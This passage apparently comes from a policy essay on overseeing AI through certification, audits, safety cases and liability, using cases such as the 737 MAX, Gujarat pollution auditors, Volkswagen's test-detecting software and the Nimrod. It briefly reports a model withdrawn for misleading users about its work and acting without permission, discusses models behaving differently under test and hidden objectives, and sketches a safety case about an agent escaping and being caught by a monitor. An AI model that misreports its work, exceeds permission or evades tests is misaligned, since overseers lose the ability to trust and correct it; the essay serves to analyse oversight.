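The revised MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back. Pilots must now train for it in a simulator. A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that move the controls without a pilot's command. Under the law, the FAA must also approve individual members of company units and may fine supervisors who interfere with them. It must review the assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating approval of a critical design feature.

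These reforms have not removed the pressure on delegated inspectors. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the same law found that Boeing's reorganised unit still left room for retaliation against inspectors. In January 2024, a door plug had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. Investigators blamed both Boeing's management of its factory and weak FAA oversight. The FAA had taken over the final inspection of each new MAX in 2019. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume this work on alternate weeks.

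The MAX shows that an authority can't properly oversee company staff who inspect their employer's work if the company also decides what information the authority receives. It doesn't show that such staff can never do these inspections, because the same system of delegation was also used for the 777.

### What changes with machine learning

Neural networks undermine the two methods that make ordinary aircraft software readable, which are tracing code to requirements and measuring test coverage. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that engineers cannot link individual weights to requirements. Coverage also becomes meaningless because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test can achieve 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing.

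The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with "learning assurance", which shifts much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. The developer must show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model will perform well enough on new inputs. EASA developed the idea with Daedalean, a company that makes flight software. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the main steps:

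1. Set requirements for the system and the conditions in which it will operate.
2. Collect and label data that match those conditions, keeping separate sets for training and testing.
3. Choose the type of model and the measures of success before training.
4. Train the model, then evaluate it on the test set and study its failures.
5. Convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, and check that it has not lost accuracy.
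6. Have an independent check confirm that the data met the requirements and that the developer used them correctly.

Engineers can then trace a model to a particular dataset and training run, though they cannot trace a weight to a requirement. EASA also asks for explanations suited to their readers. Engineers need to investigate faults, while pilots need to know when to rely on an output. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, where nobody can fully explain the internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures, which is a much weaker demand than full understanding.

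The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work and that people must remain the only decision-makers. Its members have an interest in protecting their jobs, but their lives also depend on the safety of these systems.

### Rules that are still in draft

EASA published its first proposed AI regulation, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and presents it as aviation's response to the EU AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

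The draft rules limit how critical an AI system's function may be. They also prohibit safety-related systems from learning in service, so developers must make changes offline and document them. In June 2026, EASA (2026) extended its separate technical guidance, also in draft, to systems that may operate with no person present.

The international standard for developing these systems, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. EUROCAE, the European standards body writing it with its American counterpart SAE, once planned to publish it by the end of 2025. By August 2025, the two bodies were aiming for June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). In late 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

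The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the experts and authorities drafting it have not agreed on guidance for A and B. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA also worries that the draft concentrates on how a company develops a model. The FAA wants evidence about the finished model, such as its expected error and how much a small change in the input alters the output. The MAX supports the FAA's concern because it shows that a company can complete the required steps and still deliver a dangerous product.

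Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, provided an early test with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The FAA and Collins agreed on how the company could show that the network complied with existing rules. The network is a level D function, and the pilot can ignore its advice. Christensen and colleagues cite demonstrations that fit machine learning into conventional methods up to level C, including a system that reads runway signs, but these are a weaker result than an authority's approval.

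Machine learning has therefore entered aviation at the levels where a mistake does the least harm. Even the old standard did not require anyone to trace the code at level D. This record gives little support to the claim that outside checks can replace understanding in the most dangerous uses, because authorities have so far declined to try this substitution.

Aviation also offers a precedent for an AI licence that lapses when the model changes. A related standard covers the tools engineers use to develop and check software. Under it, a tool's approval lapses when the tool changes, unless its user can show that the earlier evidence still applies. Zietsman, who promotes his own framework for AI documents, wants a similar rule for the written instructions that govern AI systems.

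### Interpretability as evidence for a landing system

In its guidance, EASA asks developers to monitor a system's inputs and outputs, and also how the system represents its situation. Valentin and colleagues tried to do this for a neural network that locates the corners of a runway in a photograph, which a landing system could use to calculate the aircraft's position.

The researchers trained the network on pictures from four sources: a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two sets of satellite images. They then broke its activations down into combinations of 512 patterns, much as a sparse autoencoder does. If a pattern appeared about equally often in all four sources, they classed it as "content", meaning something about the runway itself. If it appeared mostly in one or two, they classed it as "style", such as a simulator's colours. They set the threshold at the median, so half the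 patterns counted as content by definition.

Valentin and colleagues argue that a trustworthy network should rely mainly on content. Their network placed 82% of its weight on content, well short of the "almost all" in their abstract. A second network, which they trained from scratch, scored 80%, although its median error on new pictures was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first. The scores were therefore too close to distinguish the better network from the worse one. They consider a median error of 1.9 pixels typically acceptable, but note that errors above two pixels can misplace the aircraft by hundreds of metres.

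They also built an alarm that checks whether enough of the expected patterns are present. Using only 34 of the 512 patterns, it scored 0.96 at distinguishing pictures that show the whole runway from pictures cropped to exclude all four runway corners, where guessing would score 0.5. That task is easier than detecting when the network has misread a visible runway.

Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that all four sources might share a misleading feature, such as clear skies, which their method would class as content. They also have not yet removed individual patterns to see whether the predictions change. Their results could help an inspector find a network that relies on the wrong clues, but they fall far short of what level A requires of ordinary code.

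### Why not give the machine a check ride?

Authorities approve pilots very differently from software. They rely on experience and tests and, as with surgeons, do not examine the candidate's brain. To qualify as an airline captain in the United States, a pilot usually needs at least 1,500 hours of flying and must pass a written exam and a check ride, in which an examiner watches the pilot handle routine flying and emergencies. Airlines test their pilots again at least once a year.

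Pilots' check rides and surgeons' examinations rely on familiar facts about people. A pilot who handles an engine failure on one runway will almost certainly recognise the same emergency on another, but a neural network may not. EASA (2026) therefore advises authorities to ask for a system's operating limits and for evidence from abnormal conditions. The FAA's AI roadmap warns against treating AI as a person and keeps responsibility with the designers.

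Pilots also know when they are being tested, so airlines analyse recordings from ordinary flights, and some send observers who promise not to report individual pilots. The equivalent for AI is monitoring real use.

Even together, these checks can miss a hidden intention. In March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard. He had passed his flying tests and concealed his illness from his employer. Many airlines responded by requiring two people in the cockpit at all times.

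## Audits of firms and products: a field experiment and the record

Boeing paid the staff who checked and approved parts of its 737 MAX. Private auditors are usually in a similar position, because the firm they audit chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists tested whether auditors report more honestly when somebody else chooses and pays them.

### The Gujarat experiment

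Since 1996, Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. The rules included safeguards, such as that an audit firm could not examine the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants shopped around for lenient auditors. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking all the measurements at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking them.

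Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for 233 plants in 2009 and 2010. Another 240 plants kept the old system, and chance decided which group each plant joined. For the first group, the researchers made three changes:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random, and a plant could not dismiss its auditor.
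2. They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool.
3. They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.

In the second year, they also tied pay to accuracy. They compared each auditor's readings with the engineers', then paid 52,500 rupees per plant to the more accurate half of the auditors and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

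The engineers also visited some plants under the old system, so the researchers could count false reports in both groups. Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and a suspicious number of readings fell just below it. The changes cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both groups at once reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from picking better auditors.

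Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation in readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes hardest.

The researchers also tested adding government inspections, doubling visits from two to four a year at randomly chosen plants. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), their report to the trial's funder, reports that inspectors cited more violations, but pollution did not fall by a statistically significant amount in the preliminary analysis. Duflo and colleagues suggest that plants had little to fear from an extra visit because any penalty was still several steps away.

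The trial tested the changes to the audit system as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change needs the others. For example, re-checks would be a weak threat if plants could still reward lenient auditors by rehiring them. Even under the new system, about 30% of plants filed no audit each year, although the regulator could have closed them for this. Plants in both groups also knew the audit date in advance, so they could run their filters harder that day.

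The biggest obstacle to applying the result to AI is that re-checks only work on what inspectors can measure. A second engineer can sample the same chimney and get a similar reading if the first one was honest. An AI inspector can likewise repeat a test of how often a model refuses dangerous requests, or confirm that a company kept the records it claims. But if the available tests can't detect a hidden objective, a second inspector will miss it too, and paying inspectors to agree would reward a shared mistake. The Gujarat reforms make inspectors more honest about what they can observe, so they would help with many of the claims AI companies make, but not the ones that are hardest to check.

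### Enron and the inspection of auditors

The American energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts in partnerships kept off its own accounts. In 2000, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) say Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. To prevent the same conflict of interest in AI, they want companies to pay into a fund that would choose and pay the assessors, much as in Gujarat.

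Congress responded to Enron and similar frauds with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to the companies they audited, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms, investigates misconduct and imposes fines. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, although a committee of independent directors now makes the choice. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. American law therefore has a version of Gujarat's re-checks, but not its random assignment of auditors or its central payment.

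PCAOB inspectors read the files of selected audits and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. They found that the auditor did not have enough in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest firms, the 2024 share was 20%. An auditor can do too little work on accounts that happen to be right, so these figures don't measure how many companies published false accounts. The inspectors also choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

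Audit firms, like AI models, may behave differently if they know when someone is testing them. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. They then reviewed those audits and altered some of the files. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

An overseer that can protect auditors from pressure by their clients also needs protection from political pressure. The PCAOB's position has become less secure. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill to abolish it and give its work to its supervisor, the SEC, but the Senate dropped the proposal. That July, the board's chair left at the request of the SEC's chair. The SEC named a new chair and three other new members in January 2026, and the board's budget for the year is about 9% smaller.

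### What people expect of an audit

Auditors offer "reasonable assurance" that a company's accounts contain no error or fraud large enough to mislead investors. They base this on samples and partly on documents the company supplied. When a company fails soon after an audit, the public often asks why the auditor did not stop it, and auditors answer that they never promised to. Accounting researchers call the difference between what the public expects and what auditors deliver the audit expectation gap.

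The accounting scholar Brenda Porter divided the gap into three parts that call for different remedies. Some auditors do less than the standards require, which better enforcement could correct. The standards may also require less than the public could reasonably expect, in which case they should be rewritten. The rest of the gap comes from demand for things that no auditor could provide at an acceptable cost, and auditors can only explain that limit more clearly.

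Andersen's collapse gave researchers a rare chance to estimate how much fraud normally goes undetected. All of the firm's clients had to find new auditors at about the same time, and those auditors had good reason to examine the accounts closely. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales compared the frauds revealed at former Andersen clients with those at other companies. They estimated that only about a third of frauds at large American companies are normally detected, whether by auditors, employees, journalists or anyone else. The estimate assumes that former Andersen clients were no more dishonest than other companies and that nearly all their frauds came out. If some stayed hidden, the true detection rate is lower.

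AI audits could easily produce a similar gap. A customer who reads that independent experts examined a model may conclude that it is safe, even if the experts confirmed only two or three of the company's claims. The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would help by making auditors state how much they took on trust, but they would help less if companies advertised the audit without the level.

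### When the certifier reads the paperwork

For most of the 2000s, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with a cheaper industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel it claimed to use. Around 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved the company's design documents and quality system and visited its factory repeatedly, but it gave notice of its visits and did not test the implants. PIP's founder later admitted he had told staff to hide the industrial gel before the inspectors arrived. French regulators found the industrial gel in 2010, after surgeons reported that an unusual number of implants were rupturing.

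TÜV Rheinland argued that it had done what European law required. A German woman who sued it replied that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. In 2017, the European Union's highest court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to test devices, make surprise visits or read such business records, although they did have to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. EU law now requires certifiers of medical devices to make a surprise visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product.

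Koivula and Tlaie nevertheless recommend the TÜV organisations as a model for inspecting AI. The first began after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and local business owners formed an association to inspect and insure boilers. The PIP case does not undermine boiler inspection as a model, because a boiler inspector examines the boiler itself. An AI certifier who reads a company's test reports and safety policies is closer to TÜV Rheinland's position with PIP. To do the equivalent of testing an implant, the certifier would sample answers from the model that customers use and check that they come from the version in the reports. *Silent Updates* found that outsiders generally can't do this currently.

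### Volkswagen and the car that recognised its test

Regulators used to measure a car's exhaust in a laboratory, where a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise this test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, and turn the pollution controls fully on during it. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

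Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference without seeing the code. In 2013, they put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars, two Volkswagens and a BMW, and drove them on ordinary roads, including a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle. The Volkswagens' emissions were 5 to 35 times the limit, while the BMW's mostly stayed within it. The researchers could not tell why the Volkswagens emitted so much, but their results led California's regulator to begin its own tests.

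Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update that did not solve the problem. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its diesel models for the following year. In 2017, Moritz Contag and colleagues analysed the engine software and located the code that recognised the test. Understanding the mechanism required that analysis, but regulators had already caught the company through road measurements and their power to block sales.

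The Volkswagen case is the nearest industrial equivalent to evaluation awareness, and it supports comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. But the comparison was unusually easy for Volkswagen's cars because they broke the emissions limit on almost every journey, so checking two of them was enough. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 tasks, an inspector would need records of about 300,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. The inspector would also have to recognise the misbehaviour, and would normally have to get the records from the company.

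### Safety cases and the Nimrod

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries used safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) before AI companies did. In Britain, operators of offshore oil platforms have had to write safety cases since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people in 1988.

The author of a safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. For a coding agent that a company uses internally, the case might look like this:

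| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent will not cause serious damage (main claim) | The three claims below, and an argument that together they are enough |
| It cannot reach the internet | Attempts by skilled attackers to break out |
| A monitor would notice an attempt to escape | The share of staged attempts that the monitor caught |
| Staff would stop it in time | Timed drills |

A critic can then question each claim or point out a danger that no claim covers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers could use this method to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

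The Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft shows how a safety case can fail. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people aboard died. The year before, the Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the aircraft that was supposed to identify this kind of danger.

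Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found in the Nimrod Review (2009) that the people preparing the safety case had assumed from the beginning that the aircraft was safe, because Nimrods had flown for more than 30 years. They saw their task as documenting that safety. When BAE presented its results in 2004, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but it gave its customer the impression that the job was complete. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, accepted the work without checking it properly. The case rated a fire in the area where the leak occurred as improbable, although earlier incidents on Nimrods had pointed to the danger.

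Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of collecting support for a conclusion they had already reached. The Nimrod case also complicates Downer's argument that aircraft become safe through long service. Experience only helps if people keep investigating the warnings it produces, and the Nimrod's good record made people less curious about them.

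AI companies are now adopting the method. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for successful actions. OpenAI describes meeting the standard of a safety case as an aspiration for this documentation. It concedes that safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

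The proposed documents would cover the training, the barriers that contain the model, and the monitoring. If staff did not respond to an urgent safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically. Some other proposals address the mistakes behind the Nimrod case. According to the Chinese journalist Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the training team would look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent, and the training team would have to respond. A group including the head of safety and the chief scientist would then review the case, and any member could veto the run. Auditors would get enough access to check the case for themselves.

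The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that these guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work it says complements its safety cases, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

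Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, had earlier called the guidelines a good list of aspirations. But in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* he doubts that following all of them would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that a list of known risks can leave out the one that matters. He would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that senior managers do not hold all of them. The Nimrod case supports both points. QinetiQ was a separate company with a formal duty to give independent advice, yet it went along with its customer. An OpenAI employee who writes a dissent would have even more reason to go along, unless the company rewards people for finding real faults.

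### Audits of AI systems already in use

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, its bias-audit rule for hiring tools, since July 2023. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool without breaking the city's law.

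Few employers seem to publish audit reports or notices to candidates. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers could not say how many of the other employers broke the law, because it applies only when a tool's score replaces human judgement or counts for more than any other factor, and employers decide for themselves whether that is true of their tools. An employer whose audit goes badly therefore has a reason to decide that the law does not apply.

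The city did little to check whether companies complied. Its enforcement agency relied mainly on complaints, but applicants rarely know that software has ranked them. In December 2025, auditors for the state comptroller reported that the agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. As in Gujarat, reviewers with a different employer found problems that the first reviewers had missed.

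Medical AI gets much closer scrutiny before release, but often little afterwards. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues, which used public summaries of 692 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised. The summaries described a prospective study after the product went on sale for only 62 of the devices (9.0%). A prospective study is planned in advance instead of looking back through old records. The review may have missed studies that the summaries leave out.

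Branden Lee and colleagues (2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, some more than once, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices with no reported clinical testing had more recalls. A recall may concern a minor problem such as a display error, but the timing suggests that many faults appear soon after hospitals start using a device, when a planned study could catch them.

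### What a list of failures leaves out

Defenders of audits can fairly object to judging them by Enron, PIP, Volkswagen and the Nimrod, which are famous because inspection failed. These cases can show how inspection fails but not how often, since there is no inquiry when a finance director decides against fraud because an auditor is coming.

Randomised studies avoid this problem by comparing places with more and less inspection, and several have found that inspection changes behaviour. Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. He told some villages that government auditors would certainly examine their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. Engineers then dug up samples of each road to estimate what it should have cost. The share of spending they could not account for was 8 percentage points lower in the villages that expected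 an audit.

California's workplace safety agency chooses some of its inspections at random in dangerous industries. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared inspected workplaces with similar ones that the agency could have picked but did not. Injuries fell by 9.4% after an inspection and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs. This was a much clearer effect than the effect of the extra inspections in Gujarat, perhaps because Californian inspectors can impose fines more directly.

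Inspecting auditors also seems to help. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect local firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors in countries that allowed inspections were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The study was not randomised, so countries that allowed inspections may differ in other ways, but the result fits the evidence from Gujarat.

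AI companies have occasionally publicized a success of this kind. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had sometimes misled users about what it had done and gone ahead with tasks without permission. OpenAI's own staff ran the tests that revealed this, so the decision is stronger evidence for testing before release than for outside audits. Outsiders would probably never have learned of the problem if the company had quietly fixed it.

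## Liability and insurance: governing by responsibility for harm

A company that must pay for the harm its models cause has a reason to look for faults even without an audit. Liability also seems to spare outsiders from having to understand the model. A regulator has to decide in advance which precautions work, but under the strictest form of liability, a court only has to establish that the company caused the harm and what the harm cost. The company, which knows most about the model, decides which precautions are worth paying for.

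### When to prefer liability to regulation

The Harvard economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations:

1. Liability works better when companies know more than the authorities about the risks and how to reduce them.
2. It works worse when a company could not pay for all the harm it might do.
3. It works worse when a company might never face a lawsuit, for example because victims cannot tell who harmed them.
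4. It can save administrative costs, because courts act only after harm occurs, while inspectors also have to check companies that never cause any.

Legal and other costs reduce the saving. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that these costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

Developers of frontier AI know far more about their models than any government does, which favours liability. The case for regulation is that an AI system could do more damage than its developer can pay for, and that victims may struggle to trace the damage to the system. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) concluded that using both is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and companies sometimes escape paying.

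### A company that cannot pay for the harm it could do

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed what happens when a company could cause more harm than its assets would cover. Suppose an AI company could cause an accident costing $10 billion, but could pay at most $1 billion before going bankrupt. It can choose between four levels of safety spending.

| Spending on safety | Chance of the accident | Expected harm | Spending plus expected harm | Spending plus what the company expects to pay |
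|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2% | $200 million | $200 million | $20 million |
| $8 million | 1% | $100 million | $108 million | $18 million |
| $50 million | 0.2% | $20 million | $70 million | $52 million |
| $100 million | 0.1% | $10 million | $110 million | $101 million |

The company does best by spending $8 million, although spending $50 million would be best for society and would make the accident one-fifth as likely. The company would choose to spend $50 million only if it could pay more than $5.25 billion in damages.

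A government could require the company to buy insurance for the full $10 billion. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that such a rule tends to improve care if insurers can observe their customers' precautions, and to weaken it if they cannot. In the example, an insurer that could see the company's precautions would charge about $100 million if it spent $8 million on safety, and $20 million if it spent $50 million. The company would then save money by spending the $50 million. An insurer that could not see the precautions would have to charge the same price either way, so the company would spend nothing on safety. Compulsory insurance therefore depends on someone being able to inspect the company's safety work.

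### What the victim has to prove

Suppose an AI agent that manages prescriptions doubles a patient's dose and the patient is injured. The patient may not know which model the clinic was using, and the provider may have replaced it since. Even the same version may not repeat the error when tested. The legal rule determines what the patient has to prove.

| Rule | What the victim must prove | What the court must judge |
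|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Too little care, causation and damage | Which precautions a reasonable company would take |
| Strict liability for a dangerous activity | Causation and damage | Whether the activity caused the harm |
| Strict liability for a defective product | A defect, causation and damage | Whether the product was as safe as people could expect |
| Reversed burden of proof | Damage and whatever else the law does not presume | Whether the company has disproved fault, defect or causation |

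Courts need the most information under a negligence rule, because they have to know both how much care was appropriate and how much the company took. Negligence also leaves some harm uncompensated. In the example above, a company that spent $50 million would meet a sensible standard of care and owe nothing for the remaining $20 million of expected harm. It would therefore have too little reason to limit how many agents it runs. Shavell notes that the same problem affects research and development, which courts find hard to include in a standard of care. For AI, this problem could affect the decision to train a more dangerous model.

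A negligence rule does not solve the problem of limited assets either. The company with $1 billion would pay $50 million to meet the standard, but it expects a total cost of only $18 million if it ignores the standard and risks bankruptcy.

Strict liability makes a company pay even for harm it causes despite taking reasonable care, so the company has a reason to reconsider whether to carry out a risky activity as well as how carefully to do it. On its own, strict liability gives victims no financial reason to be careful. Courts can correct this by reducing or refusing compensation to careless victims.

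Reversing the burden of proof helps claimants most when the facts are unclear. If nobody can explain why the model doubled the dose, the side that has to prove its case loses. A legislature that puts this burden on the developer decides who should pay for the uncertainty, even if the law does nothing to reduce it.

Courts could also raise damages to make up for cases that victims cannot prove. If a company pays for only a quarter of the harm it causes, courts following Shavell's rule would multiply each award by four. But the increase does nothing to deter a company that could not pay even the original award.

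### The European Union's directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) takes a middle course between ordinary product liability and a reversed burden of proof. It replaces a 1985 law and defines software as a product. In the text lawmakers approved, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the explanatory recitals add that this covers AI systems, including those people use over the internet.

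Suppose an AI health assistant confuses two medicines and its user ends up in hospital. A claim would go roughly as follows:

1. The user argues that the assistant is a product. The company might reply that the claim is about information, which the recitals say is not a product. They give e-books and media files as examples, so courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's answers belong in the same group.
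2. The user presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, and the court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the request proportionate and protect trade secrets, but it can require the company to present complex material in an understandable form.
3. If the company does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the assistant was defective. It makes the same presumption if the assistant obviously malfunctioned, or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
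4. If the company does disclose the evidence, but technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the user only has to show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the injury. The court then presumes the rest.
5. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The recitals cite having to explain "the inner workings of an AI system" as an example of excessive difficulty. The user does not have to say which features of the system make it hard to explain. But lawmakers wanted to avoid fully reversing the burden of proof, so a user with no evidence that a defect was likely would still lose.

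Test results could supply that evidence. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 case in which the EU's highest court allowed courts to treat a pacemaker as defective if its product group failed unusually often, without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. Similar reasoning could work for AI. If the same version of the health assistant still existed, an expert could run it thousands of times and count how often it confuses the medicines, without having to explain the error.

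Under the directive, only people, not companies, can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, with some exclusions for work use. Discrimination and purely financial losses do not count by themselves, so a job applicant whom an AI tool unfairly rejected would need to use another law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people prove that AI had harmed them through somebody's fault, but abandoned it in 2025.

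A company can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not what the company itself knew. A well-hidden objective might still count as such a defect, since no current method reliably finds one. Another recital, however, states that a manufacturer remains responsible if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them, so the conflict may need a court ruling.

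The defence could become harder to use as inspection improves. If a company can still update its software, the test under the recitals covers the whole time the product is under the company's control, so an inspection method invented after release could count against it. Member states may also keep existing laws that exclude the defence, or remove it for particular kinds of product.

The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the original date of 9 December. The 1985 law still governs older products, but the recitals treat a substantially modified product as new, even if the modification comes from an update or the system's own continued learning. An AI model released in November 2026 could therefore come under the new rules later.

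### What happened with small aircraft and nuclear power

American law provided a test of what happens when liability ends. By the early 1990s, makers of small aircraft blamed lawsuits for much of their industry's decline, and Cessna had stopped making piston-engined planes. In 1994, Congress barred most claims against these manufacturers once an aircraft was more than 18 years old. People on the ground could still sue, and so could victims of a manufacturer that had concealed a danger from the FAA.

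*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, 2012) examined what happened as aircraft passed the age limit. An aircraft became less likely to have an accident once its manufacturer was exempt from liability, whereas accidents should have increased if liability had been preventing them. Pilots and owners also took more care, presumably because they could no longer expect the manufacturer to pay.

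The study is a reason not to make developers pay for everything their customers do with AI. A business that gives an agent access to its bank account can prevent some accidents itself, and may be less careful if it expects the developer to cover any loss. But the study provides little evidence about how liability affects design, because manufacturers had designed and sold the exempt aircraft long before the exemption. It also provides little evidence about victims who never chose to use the product and could not have prevented the accident.

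Nuclear power shows how a government can handle harm too large for one company to cover. Private insurers would not fully cover a major reactor accident, so the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what the industry would have to pay. Today each site must carry about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large American reactors share the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a surcharge. Together these provide about $16 billion. If that ran out, Congress would decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

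After a serious enough accident, owners must also give up many of their usual defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence, but they still have to prove that the accident harmed them. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, including payments to people who had evacuated. But courts rejected cancer claims in ten test cases because the evidence did not show that the plaintiffs had received enough radiation.

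A liability cap weakens each owner's reason to prevent the worst accidents. But sharing the cost of accidents gives owners a reason to watch one another, because one careless owner can cost all the others money. We can't tell from the safety record how strong either effect is, because serious accidents are rare and federal regulators inspect the same reactors closely.

Removing the cap would not solve the problem of limited assets. Japanese law makes reactor operators liable without limit, but the owner of the Fukushima plant failed to prepare for a tsunami as large as the one that struck in 2011. Compensation has since exceeded 10 trillion yen, and the company has needed government support to pay it.

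### Punitive damages for near misses

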